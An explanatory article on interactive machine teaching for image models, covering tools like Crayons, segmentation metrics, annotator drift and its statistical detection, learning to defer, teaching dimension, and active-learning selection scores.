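# Interactive machine teaching: how people label, correct and steer image models

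## How a person teaches an image model through an interface

In interactive machine teaching, a person builds or repairs a computer model in repeated rounds. This person, the teacher, gives the model labelled examples or corrections through an interface, sees how the output changes, and decides what to give next. The teacher knows the subject, such as skin disease, plant roots or cells under a microscope, but doesn't need to know how to program. The method's use with images dates back to at least 2003, when people with no background in machine learning used it to make a camera pick out a hand. Physicians have since used it to outline hearts in CT scans, and biologists have used it to outline cells.

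### What the models produce

An image classifier takes a whole picture and outputs a category, usually with a score, such as "benign, 0.93". A detector outputs a box around each object it finds, along with the object's category. A segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel, and the pixels that share a category form a region, which practitioners call a mask.

Training works in much the same way for all of these models. Each model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program runs the model on images for which people have supplied the right answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label can help reduce the error, so the model may learn patterns that a person would consider irrelevant, which causes many of the problems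 in teaching.

A model can also do well on its training images and badly on everything else; in the extreme case, it has memorized them. So the people building it set aside some images, called held-out images, that they never use for teaching, and measure the model on those alone. Interactive sessions need this test too, because the teacher has only seen the output improve on the images they were correcting. After watching it improve for an hour, the teacher may be tempted to skip the test.

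A log of the teacher's corrections is also an incomplete record of the model's errors. Sporring (2026) points out in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* that an error enters the log only if the image comes up on the screen and the teacher attends to the right spot, recognises the error and bothers to mark it. A region without a correction may be right, or nobody may have looked at it.

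For a classifier the score on held-out images can be as plain as the share it labels correctly. Outlines need something finer, since an outline is rarely just right or wrong, and the two usual measures both compare the model's region A with a reference region B that a person has drawn:

- IoU (intersection over union) = pixels in both A and B ÷ pixels in A or B or both
- Dice = 2 × pixels in both A and B ÷ (pixels in A + pixels in B)

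IoU and Dice both run from 0, no overlap, to 1, a perfect match. Suppose outlines A and B cover 100 pixels each and share 80. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 pixels, so IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Dice for the same outlines is 160/200, or 0.80. Dice equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so it is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. A Dice of 0.80 in one study is therefore a worse score than an IoU of 0.75 in another, which corresponds to a Dice of 0.86. People also use IoU to score a detector's boxes.

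### The loop, as Crayons ran it

*Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a company's product group ordinarily builds a model, a process in which one pass typically takes weeks. The person with the problem collects data and writes labelling guidelines, and an outside workforce labels perhaps 50,000 examples. If the guidelines then turn out to be wrong, the process starts again. Otherwise, a specialist picks the algorithm, engineers adjust the features (the measured properties of the input from which the model computes its output), and the model is tested on live traffic.

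Crayons cut the pass to seconds. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, built it for designers who wanted to use a camera as an input device and knew nothing about image processing. Someone who wants to track a hand goes through these steps:

1. Load some photographs and create two "crayons", Skin and Background, each with its own colour.
2. Paint a few strokes of each colour on the first photograph. Most of the pixels stay unpainted.
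3. Ask for a classifier. Crayons fits a decision tree to the painted pixels and applies it to every pixel in the image. A decision tree is a branching series of threshold tests, such as whether the redness of the surrounding block of pixels exceeds some value; Crayons has about 175 such measurements per pixel to pick from.
4. Look at the result, which Crayons lays over the photograph as a semi-transparent layer. The designer can make it fainter or stronger to compare it with the hand underneath.
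5. Paint over the places where the result is wrong, and ask again. When the first photograph comes out acceptably, go on to the next.

In Fails and Olsen's example, the first decision tree labels too much of the hand as background, so the designer paints the missing parts as skin. The second tree labels most of the hand as skin but also some of the background, and another round of painting corrects this.

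Fails and Olsen wanted Crayons to build each tree within one to three seconds, because a longer wait would interrupt the cycle of training and correction. They gave up some quality for speed by having Crayons search for each measurement's threshold only among the middle fifth of the values. They argued that designers make up for a weaker tree by correcting it sooner.

In their own trial, five briefly trained users worked on four problems until the classifier agreed with a hand-made reference on 98% of pixels. Identifying skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average, paper cards on a table 2 minutes 30 seconds, a toy-sized robot car on a carpet 1 minute 2 seconds, and a laser spot 39 seconds. Users who painted only a little before each retraining often finished sooner than those who painted at length. Four of the five said they paid most attention to what the classifier was getting right and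 wrong.

Those times are weaker evidence of classifier quality than they seem, because the classifiers were compared with the reference only on the training images, not on held-out ones. Agreement over all pixels is also a lenient test for a small target. Crayons was designed for images of 320 by 240 pixels, or 76,800 pixels in total. If a laser spot covers 100 of them, a classifier that labels the entire image "background" agrees with the reference on 99.87% of pixels but has an IoU of zero for the spot.

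In *Interactive machine learning* (2003), Fails and Olsen compared two fitting algorithms inside the same loop to test how much quality one can trade for speed. Sporring reports that ten users trained a skin classifier to 97.5% agreement with the reference, once with each algorithm, in counterbalanced order. The two order groups averaged 3:06 and 3:51 with the algorithm that generalised better but took longer to fit, and 10:35 and 10:26 with the one that fitted faster.

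The slower update gave the faster session, probably because it needed fewer rounds and people spend most of each round looking and painting. In an invented example where looking and painting take 15 seconds per round, forty rounds with a one-second fit take 640 seconds, while twelve rounds with a three-second fit take 216. An algorithm that generalises well produces correct output for many unpainted pixels from a few strokes, so the teacher has less to fix. Fails and Olsen tested only ten people on one task and reported no confidence intervals or significance tests, but the gap was roughly threefold whichever algorithm came first, so practice alone does not explain it. The length of a whole session is therefore a much better basis for choosing a tool than the advertised speed of one update.

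The loop also depends on the teacher. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, list imprecise and inconsistent users first among the design problems, and add that people who teach badly without realising it will blame the system. Crayons had no safeguard against annotator drift, where a teacher's labels for the same kind of image shift over time, or over-trust, where a teacher accepts displayed outputs more often than their accuracy warrants.

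### Who chooses the examples

In Crayons the designer decides where to paint, whereas in active learning the model chooses what the person labels. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a learner that picks examples from an unlabelled pool by some criterion, such as highest uncertainty, and a person who labels each one. This can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, but it can also tire people. The paper recounts an experiment in which people taught a robot that kept asking questions. Participants found the constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. A person answering an image model's queries is in a similar position.

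In interactive machine learning, the person steers the model. Amershi and colleagues describe the model's updates as rapid (it changes at once), focused (it changes in one respect) and incremental (it changes a little), so the user can see the effect of one input before giving another. They credit Fails and Olsen with bringing the term into human-computer interaction, although Ware and colleagues had already used it in *Interactive machine learning* (2001) for letting users build classifiers. In Dudley and Kristensson's account, the software may select some of the images for review as long as the user remains the main driver and controls the system's overall behaviour.

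In practice the two arrangements mix. Crayons gave its users no guidance on which pixels to label or when to stop. To address this, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from the university where Crayons was built, tried seven active-learning techniques to guide users' labeling and an accuracy estimate to help them decide when to stop. That decision is difficult. Dudley and Kristensson contrast training a model, which has no definite point of completion, with drawing a machine part, which is finished once the drawing specifies the part completely.

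Machine teaching gives the person still more control. Simard and colleagues define the field as research that tries to make the teacher more productive, whereas machine learning research tries to improve the learner. They compare teaching to programming, with the learning algorithm in the role of the compiler. A teacher inspects, edits the knowledge given to the model, trains and tests, much as a programmer inspects, edits the code, compiles and tests. That knowledge may include labels, features, the division of a category into sub-categories, and constraints such as "no image can belong to both of these classes".

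Simard and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in the analogy. Retraining one large model on additional examples can spoil cases that it previously got right, and then somebody has to test everything again. They propose breaking the problem into small parts that a teacher can build and check separately, as programmers do. It is less clear how to do that with current image models. Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models* that detectors rely on deep networks, which give the people building them little control over how the model develops, and that people often communicate with the system only through labels.

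People would give a model more information if the interface accepted it. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2019) had subject experts use office materials instead of software to teach a person who played the part of the learning system. The experts conveyed knowledge beyond labels and judged the learner by more than its predictions.

Ramos, Meek and colleagues combine the quick rounds with the larger role for the teacher in *Interactive machine teaching*, and design the result for subject experts who are not machine-learning specialists. The teacher's work has three parts. Planning means deciding which images and sub-categories to give the model, and in what order. Explaining means giving labels and whatever else the interface accepts. Reviewing means examining what the model now does and deciding whether to change the plan.

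Crayons let the designer explain by painting and made reviewing easy with an overlay, but planning happened outside the tool, when the designer collected the photographs. This planning mattered because a skin tracker needs photographs of people with a variety of skin colours, as Fails and Olsen warned, and careful painting can't make up for a skin colour that is missing from the set.

Many real systems don't fit any of the three names cleanly. For example, a program may propose the image while the teacher chooses where to mark it. Sporring recommends recording who made each choice, which gives a reader more information than one label for the whole system.

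### What a correction changes

When a teacher redraws the edge of a tumour, the outline on the screen moves, but the teacher can't tell from the screen whether the correction has made a lasting change to the model.

A correction may affect only the current output. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, produces a mask from clicks and boxes given as prompts. More clicks improve that mask but don't change the model's weights, so the corrections don't carry over to the next image.

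The system may store a person's input and consult it later. MultiverSeg keeps each completed image with its mask and gives these pairs to the model as context for the next image. This can improve the segmentation of later images without changing the model's weights, but only as long as the stored pairs are kept.

A person's corrections can also change the model's weights. Cellpose 2.0, a program for outlining cells, retrains on the masks a person has corrected before it processes the next image. RootPainter, which segments images such as those of plant roots, trains on the accumulated marks while the person keeps working. Crayons also learns from a person's marks, but it builds a new decision tree instead of updating weights. Changing the weights does not necessarily produce lasting learning. Sporring cites BIFSeg, which adjusts a network's weights to the one scan that the clinician is segmenting.

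These differences determine what a reported success means. In one test that Sporring summarises, five people outlined organoids (small lab-grown clusters of cells) with a microscopy version of Segment Anything and with CellPose. Both took 0.7 seconds per object. CellPose scored higher on segmentation accuracy for the annotations themselves (0.76 against 0.72), but the Segment Anything version scored higher on the test images (0.51 against 0.42). The exact margins deserve little weight because only five people took part. Still, someone choosing a tool by the finished annotations alone would have picked CellPose, which did worse on the test images. That would have been the right choice if they needed only a single batch of outlines.

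### A right answer for the wrong reason

Everything so far assumes that the teacher can see the model's errors, which isn't always true. Suppose a dermatologist is teaching a classifier to label photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. She has 2,000 labelled photographs, 1,000 of each. Of the benign photographs, 500 show a coloured plaster beside the lesion, because one of the clinics that supplied them used plasters on patients with harmless moles. None of the malignant photographs shows a plaster.

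The plaster is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but is not what the teacher means by the category. The rule "benign if there is a plaster, otherwise malignant" ignores the skin, yet it labels 1,500 of the 2,000 photographs (75%) correctly, including every photograph with a plaster. Training can therefore reduce the gap between the model's output and the labels by associating the plaster with "benign", and nothing in the procedure prevents this.

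The dermatologist now opens a photograph of a harmless mole with a plaster next to it. The model correctly outputs "benign", and because she is looking for mistakes to fix, as the Crayons users did, she goes on to the next image. Testing on held-out images won't reveal that the model relies on the plaster if they come from the same 2,000 photographs, since plasters appear in them in the same pattern and the plaster rule again scores about 75%. The problem appears when a patient with a melanoma is wearing a plaster and the model outputs "benign".

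A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image said to have influenced the output, might have revealed the plaster earlier if it was accurate. Even after finding the shortcut, she could not repair the model by correcting labels, because the labels on all 500 photographs are already correct. She needs photographs in which a plaster appears beside a malignant lesion, or an interface that lets her tell the model to ignore the plaster.

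## Defining the category and keeping labels consistent

In the plaster example, all 2,000 labels were correct, and the photographs caused the problem. In many projects, the labels are less reliable. Suppose the same dermatologist sorts photographs by whether a mole has an irregular border. In the first week, she calls a slightly notched edge regular. By the fourth week, after several hundred moles, she calls the same kind of edge irregular. The model trains on both answers, and the training program can't determine which one reflects her current view. If the held-out images were labeled in the first week, predictions that match her current view of these edges will count as errors.

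Annotator drift like this can have three causes. The annotator's idea of the category may have changed as she saw examples, which is called concept evolution. She may have been tired or inattentive. Or the project may have changed its instructions or staff partway through. A break helps with tiredness, but an annotator who has refined her definition needs to revise her old labels instead. It is a mistake to treat her as careless, because her later labels may well be better.

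Some labels are inconsistent because the image is ambiguous, not because of drift. Competent dermatologists may split evenly over a blurred photograph today and again next year. A single label would hide that ambiguity, so the project should keep several labels for such an image.

The images can also change while the labeller stays the same, for instance when a new clinic starts sending more advanced cases. A rise in "irregular" labels therefore doesn't prove that the labeller has changed. Machine-learning researchers study such changes in the data under the confusingly similar name "concept drift". *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for streams of data that change over time until an existing model becomes obsolete.

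### How a definition changes during labelling

Simard and colleagues list concept evolution, in which people's categories shift, as one of the productivity problems that machine-learning research has not addressed. The term comes from *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014), which reports five experiments, including a controlled lab study, on these shifts and on an interface meant to help people handle them.

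In a study reported in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37. Slips and hard cases could account for some of those changes, but such changes should go in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, a chi-square test of symmetry found that the changes were lopsided. (With 37 changed yes-or-no labels, a split of 25 to 12 is enough to reach significance at the 5% level.) If machine-learning experts drift this much in a month, subject experts new to labelling probably will too.

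An ordinary labelling interface shows an item and offers two labels, such as "cat" and "not cat". A person who sees a poster of a cat has to choose one, and the poster is then mixed in with everything else given that label. When another cat poster appears 60 items later, she has to remember how she labelled the first one.

Structured labelling keeps the piles and lets her make groups inside them. She can put the poster in its own group and tag that group "cat poster", while the clear cases go in "definitely cat" and "definitely not cat". The tag reminds her of the decision when the next poster arrives. She can also move, merge and split groups. If she later decides that posters don't count as cats, she can move the whole group across in one action. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items to help her decide.

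Amershi reports that people labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with the traditional interface, revised their labels more and preferred it. The differences in consistency, revisions and number of groups were all statistically significant. The extra revisions take effort, but they are part of how the technique works, since it helps people find their earlier decisions and correct them. Amershi gives no labelling times, so a team considering structured labelling should time it on a pilot batch first.

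A person can apply a poor definition consistently. The groups also help catch this problem, because a colleague can look through them and object to one. The technique doesn't depend on text, so the dermatologist could keep a group called "hair across the edge" and decide about it once, at the end, when she has seen 40 examples instead of one.

### Learning from disagreement

Unclear cases show up sooner with several labellers, because people disagree about them. Projects usually try to prevent disagreement by writing detailed guidelines in advance and screening out workers who do badly. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) argues that complete guidelines are often prohibitively hard to write, even for categories that seem simple. If the guidelines for labelling cats don't mention cat posters, two honest workers may label them differently, and rejecting one of the workers doesn't make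 the category any clearer.

Revolt, a crowdsourcing system, uses disagreements between workers to find ambiguous items and groups related ones together. The project's owner decides how to label each group after seeing them. In experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but it cost more than traditional crowd labelling. If the definition changes, the owner can recover part of that cost by relabelling the same groups instead of collecting new labels. A version in which workers collaborated was also more accurate and cost less than one without collaboration.

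Park (2024) tested a similar, later system, DynamicLabels, which helps practitioners revise their labels using feedback from a crowd. The 16 participants worked with two datasets, and the system revealed conflicts and edge cases that they could have overlooked. These methods suit the start of a project, when the definition is still easy to change, but they don't address labeller fatigue.

People still disagree about some images after the owner has settled every group. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, each with about 51 human labels, which is enough to show how people's answers split. If 30 people label a blurry photograph a cat and 21 label it a dog, a project can train on "59% cat, 41% dog" instead of just "cat".

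Having people label the same images more than once helps to distinguish ambiguous images from annotators whose labelling has drifted. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) argues for measuring each annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels as well as the agreement between annotators. Its review of language research found that papers rarely report annotators' agreement with themselves. In its experiments with four text tasks, annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. An annotator who disagrees with her colleagues but reliably repeats her own labels is probably using a different definition. If she doesn't reliably repeat her own labels either, the cause could be an unclear image, an unclear definition or poor attention. The next step is to check whether her colleagues are also inconsistent on the same images.

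### One annotator, six months later

To make the labels consistent, one expert annotator outlined and named every object in ADE20K, a dataset of about 25,000 pictures of everyday scenes. The annotator kept a dictionary of names and added to it constantly. Even late in the project, about one in every 300 outlined objects needed a new class.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, had this annotator redo 61 randomly chosen images after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. The other 17.6% divided almost equally by type of difference, but the medians look quite different from the means:

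| Difference between the two versions | Mean share of pixels | Median share of pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outline drawn differently | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Object named differently | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Object missing from one version | 5.9% | 2.6% |

In at least half of the images, the names hardly changed between rounds. Most of the average difference in naming came from a few images where a large region was renamed, such as one where the annotator called the same ground "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. A rule about when to use "snow" would fix that. Outlines vary a little in nearly every image, and no definition will prevent this, because people don't trace an object such as a tree exactly the same way twice. Missing objects have more to do with thoroughness, since the annotator sometimes overlooked small things in crowded scenes.

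The repeat measures how much the labels changed, but we can't tell from it whether the annotator's standard shifted, because Zhou and colleagues don't report which names replaced which. "Car" may have changed to "truck" as often as the reverse.

They also gave 20 images to two outside annotators with labelling experience, whose labels differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. For the closer of the two, 35.8% of pixels belonged to missing objects, 14.9% had different names and 7.9% had different outlines. The outsiders marked an average of 16 segments per image, against the expert's 29. A change of staff would evidently have changed these labels far more than six months did, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of images. The largest part of the disagreement was over how much to label, which a project can settle with a written instruction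 and a few worked examples before anyone new starts.

### Lapses and fatigue

CIFAR-10H also shows how labeling changes within a single sitting, because it preserves the order of each worker's answers. Its 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. People already know these categories, so concept evolution can't explain much of any decline in label quality.

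Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks, which had a pass mark of 75%.

Some falls of this size would happen by luck. Workers got 94.9% of images right on average. If a worker's true accuracy stays at 95%, the difference between the scores on two sets of 100 images has a standard deviation of

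√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A fall of more than 10 points is then more than three standard deviations, and chance would produce only one or two such falls among 2,571 such workers. But less accurate workers' scores vary more. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation is 5.7 points, and about 3 workers in 100 would show such a fall without any change in attention. If the crowd included 300 workers at that level, they alone would account for about ten of the 18.

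The count of 18 suggests real drift but doesn't prove it. Chance produces as many rises as falls, so Mou and colleagues could have checked this simply by counting the workers whose accuracy rose by more than 10 points, but they report only the falls.

The records of individual workers are more convincing. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered. A worker who is normally right 95% of the time does not get 17 out of 20 wrong by chance. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so image difficulty doesn't explain the errors.

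The worker with the temporary collapse passed nine of the ten attention checks. The checks were spread over 200 images, about one in every 20, so a lapse of 20 images would include only one of them. Attention checks catch people who never try, but they can easily miss someone who stops trying for a few minutes.

Large falls were also rare, affecting 0.7% of workers. This doesn't show that they would stay rare in longer sessions or with harder images, and 100 images in each half are too few to detect a fall of three points.

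Evidence about changes over a working day comes mostly from radiology. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms in a workshop. Specificity, the share of normal images that readers correctly call normal, was 82.74% early in the morning and 71.70% late in the morning. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020) also single out the late afternoon in *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, a conference paper from the same study. They report that the effect is on readers' ability to recognise normal images.

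The 11-point drop is large, but a single radiologist may not show the same drop over a morning. The study grouped existing readings by the hour and adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but people who read at different hours may differ in other ways. A third of the test cases were malignant, far more than in ordinary screening. Lower specificity can also mean that readers changed their standard and called images suspicious more readily, not necessarily because they were tired.

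Studies of routine work also find time-of-day patterns. One, used by Mou and colleagues, compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. Agreement between the two generally fell over the day, with a partial recovery around midday. According to Radiology Business' *‘Hungry judge effect’*, researchers at NYU Langone Health found that average suspicion scores varied with the hour across more than 35,000 prostate MRI readings by 26 radiologists. The mix of patients may also vary with the hour, however, which is a good reason to test one's own labellers on images shown in a controlled order.

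### Detecting drift

Most of the preparation has to happen before labelling starts:

1. Shuffle the images. If all the photographs from one clinic come first, a difference between clinics will look like a change in the labeller.
2. Show some images a second time without marking them as repeats, after a gap long enough that the labeller is unlikely to remember them. Draw them at random from everything she has labelled. If they all come from images she first called irregular, every change can only be towards "regular", and the test of direction is worthless.
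3. Mix in a fixed set of reference images at regular intervals, with labels that several people have agreed on. Include plain cases as well as borderline ones.
4. Store the time, the labeller and the version of the instructions with every label.
5. Count the changes on the repeats in each direction, and test whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce.

Suppose the dermatologist sees 80 hidden repeats and changes her label on 14. She agrees with herself on 66 of 80, or 82.5%. If she is merely uncertain about borderline moles, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's exact test uses this fact and ignores the 66 unchanged labels. With n changes, of which k went in the less common direction, the two-sided p-value is

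p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n, and p cannot exceed 1. For 12 changes to "irregular" and 2 to "regular", this gives 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 16,384, or about 0.013.

| Changed to "irregular" | Changed to "regular" | Agreement | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7 | 82.5% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4 | 82.5% | 0.18 |
| 11 | 3 | 82.5% | 0.057 |
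| 12 | 2 | 82.5% | 0.013 |

The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish a 7 to 7 split from a 12 to 2 split. A 7 to 7 split means the labeler is applying the same standard inconsistently, and a clearer definition or several labels per image may help. Her standard has changed if the split is 12 to 2.

A high p-value is only weak evidence that her labelling standard hasn't shifted, because 80 repeats is a small sample. If 70% of her changes really tend towards "irregular", a test on 14 changes will give a significant result only about 16% of the time. With 320 repeats and 56 changes, the chance rises to roughly 85%. A project that can collect only 80 repeats should look at the changed images instead of waiting for a significant result.

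The test also doesn't identify the cause, since a tired person may fall back on whichever answer is easier. Timing helps narrow it down. Fatigue should lift after a night's sleep, and it tends to cause errors on clear reference images as well as difficult ones. Concept evolution persists the next morning and mostly affects borderline images. New instructions abruptly change the labels of everyone who follows them at a known date, while a change of staff does so when the new person starts. The model can also influence a person's labels if she has begun to accept its suggestions or adjust her goal to what it does well. Showing her the 12 images and asking why she changed her mind can also help, since she may be able to state the new rule in one sentence.

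### What to do once a standard has moved

If the new standard is the right one for the project, the old labels need revision. If the 80 repeats were a random sample of 2,000 early labels, about 300 of the 2,000 would change from "regular" to "irregular" and about 50 the other way. The dermatologist should therefore start with the images she first called regular. If she has kept the images in groups, she may need to open only one or two groups.

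She should also write down the new definition with a few borderline examples and give it a version number. The held-out labels have to follow the version the model is supposed to learn. Otherwise, a model that reproduced her current labels perfectly would match her early ones on only about 82.5% of images, and a reader would mistake the difference for model error.

When nobody has time to relabel, the training program can give older labels less weight. This is crude, because it also weakens correct old labels on clear cases. It is the wrong correction for fatigue, because the suspect labels then come from the end of each session rather than the start of the project. In that case, it makes more sense to relabel those images and shorten the sessions.

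Another option is to send each image to whichever is more reliable at that moment, the person or the model. In learning to defer, a system has a classifier and a rule for handing images over to an expert. The ideal rule compares two probabilities for image x at time t, and hands the image over if

P(expert is right on x at time t) ≥ P(classifier's top category is right on x).

If the classifier has a 90% chance of being right, the image goes to an expert who is currently right 95% of the time, but not to one who has dropped to 80%. Standard methods treat the expert's reliability as constant. Mou and colleagues let it vary, either by learning a separate deferral setting for each position in the sequence or by using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one image to the next. The recurrent network also uses whether the expert's most recently checked answer was correct.

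They tested this on photographs with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H workers. With the recurrent version, the combined system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points more accurate than a system that ignores time. When they replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The replay is not fully independent, because Mou and colleagues had computed the accuracy curves from the same 200 answers per worker. The system had therefore already learned when each worker's attention would fail. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced its performance by at most 0.36 points, which confirms that most of the gain came from knowing in advance when accuracy would drop. People who run labelling projects don't have that information. When a simulated expert's accuracy dropped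 unexpectedly, feedback helped by at most 0.58 points for the worker with the sharp late decline.

Their chest X-ray test has a similar limit. Drift within the range of accuracy measured for real radiologists was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it and call the result a stress test. They have not tried the method with working clinicians. They also note that a system that rarely consults the expert can't detect when the expert's accuracy has recovered, and that an employer could use the reliability records to monitor individual workers.

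The method also assumes that the right label for an image never changes. That is reasonable for a tired radiologist reading X-rays. But if the dermatologist has refined her definition of an irregular border, the system will treat her new labels as errors because they conflict with the old ones. It will then start withholding images from her, even though only she knows what the category now means.

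## Choosing which images to label

Once the dermatologist has settled what she means by an irregular border, she has to decide which photographs to label. She may have 10,000 of them and time for a few hundred. She can take them at random, let the model pick them through active learning, or pick them herself.

### Finding a cut-off on a line

An example that uses a single measurement shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a program scores the irregularity of each mole's border from 0 to 1, and the dermatologist calls everything from 0.62 upwards irregular. The program has to use her labels to find this cut-off to within 0.01. To do that, it needs one mole she has labelled regular and one she has labelled irregular whose scores differ by at most 0.01.

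If she labels n moles at random and their scores are spread evenly, the nearest labelled moles on either side of the cut-off are each about 1/n away on average, so the gap between them averages about 2/n. She needs about 200 labels to bring the average gap down to 0.01, and about 475 to be 95% sure the gap is that small.

An active-learning program can instead use binary search, picking the mole in the middle of the range where the cut-off might be. The mole at 0.5 is regular, so the cut-off must be higher. The mole at 0.75 is irregular, so the cut-off lies between the two, and the program picks the mole at 0.625 next. Each label halves the range. After seven labels, the range runs from 0.617 to 0.625, a width of 1/2⁷, or about 0.008.

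A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to label only two moles, a regular one at 0.615 and an irregular one at 0.625. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through the same problem with a tolerance of 0.001. At that tolerance, random selection takes on the order of 1,000 labels and binary search about 10, but the teacher still needs only two.

Binary search depends on correct answers. If the dermatologist mistakenly calls the mole at 0.5 irregular, the program discards the upper half of the range and ends up just below 0.5, however many more labels she gives. Binary search also picks moles closer and closer to the cut-off, where she is least consistent. Random selection is slower, but one mistake among 200 labels has little effect if the program chooses the cut-off that fits the most labels.

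### Teaching dimension

The target's teaching dimension is the smallest number of labelled examples that singles it out from all the alternatives. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* credits the idea to Goldman and Kearns (1995) and calls it the most popular measure of how teachable a concept is. If the dermatologist lines up 100 moles by irregularity and her cut-off falls between the 62nd and the 63rd, labelling those two rules out every other cut-off, so the teaching dimension is 2. If she considers all 100 irregular, labelling the least irregular one is enough, so the teaching dimension is 1.

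These small numbers depend on assumptions that rarely hold when a person teaches an image model. The teacher has to know the target, but a dermatologist who recognises an irregular border usually can't express its irregularity as a number, and her definition may still be changing. She also needs suitable photographs, and the collection may not contain two moles that close to the cut-off.

The teacher also has to know how the learner works. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a line y = θx, where the teacher wants θ = 1. One example, x = 1 and y = 1, is enough to teach an ordinary least-squares learner. Many learners shrink their estimates towards zero to avoid fitting noise, and one such learner computes θ = xy ÷ (x² + 1). The same example then gives θ = 1/2, so the teacher has to show y = 2 instead to get θ = 1. To know a deep network this completely, a teacher would need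 its starting weights, the error measure and the size of each adjustment. Even then, finding the best set of examples can take an impractical amount of computation.

Classic teaching dimension also assumes that the learner keeps every rule that fits the examples and discards the rest. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that modern learners use optimisation to find a single rule, so the classic results don't apply. It calculates the teaching dimension for three linear methods, which are much simpler than a deep network. Two photographs of moles differ in lighting, skin colour and hair as well as in the moles' borders, and a deep network could use any of these differences to fit both labels.

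### How a model selects images

Photographs don't lie on a line with a midpoint, so active-learning programs give each unlabelled image a score and request labels for the highest-scoring ones. A common score is predictive entropy, which *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) includes among its rules for image classifiers. If the model gives category y the probability p(y), the entropy in bits is

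H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over all categories. With two categories, H is 1 bit when the model gives each 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% to 10%, and 0.08 bits at 99% to 1%.

High entropy can have two causes. The model may have seen too few similar images, in which case a label will help. Or the photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell, and a label will teach the model little. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) tries to tell these cases apart by comparing several candidate models that all fit the labels so far:

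BALD = H(average of the candidates' predictions) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

*Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (2020) obtains the candidates by dropout, running one network several times on the same image with a different random part of it switched off each time. *On uncertainty estimation in active learning for image segmentation* (2020) uses the same method to calculate entropy and BALD for segmentation. The invented example below has two candidates.

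| Photograph | Candidate 1, chance of benign | Candidate 2, chance of benign | Entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mole too blurred to judge | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unusual mole | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Very unusual mole | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Melanoma next to a plaster | 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Entropy ranks the first three photographs equally, because the average prediction is 50/50 for each. BALD gives the blurred mole a score of zero, because every candidate model predicts 50/50 for it, and gives higher scores to the photographs on which the candidates' predictions differ. A project that selects by entropy can therefore spend much of its labelling budget on images that are too unclear to classify.

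Retraining a deep network takes too long to repeat after every label, so programs usually request labels in batches. The highest-scoring images may then be near-duplicates, such as ten photographs of one very unusual mole. BatchBALD deals with this by scoring the batch as a whole. If two copies of a mole photograph score 1 bit each, adding their scores gives 2 bits, but BatchBALD gives the pair 1 bit because the label of one copy settles the label of the other. Core-set selection seeks diversity more directly by picking images that are spread out across the features the network computes. Sporring cautions that this doesn't guarantee coverage of rare segmentation errors.

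### Labels that cost more than others

Some images take much longer to label than others. This matters most in segmentation, where a person may need two clicks to outline a wall and a hundred for a bicycle. CEREALS, a method for segmenting street scenes, predicts how many clicks each region of an image will take and weighs this against the model's uncertainty about the region.

Sporring reports five simulated runs on Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs. CEREALS reached 95% of the IoU (averaged over categories) of a model trained on all the labels, using 17.07% of the clicks needed for full labeling. Selecting regions by entropy alone took 33.76%.
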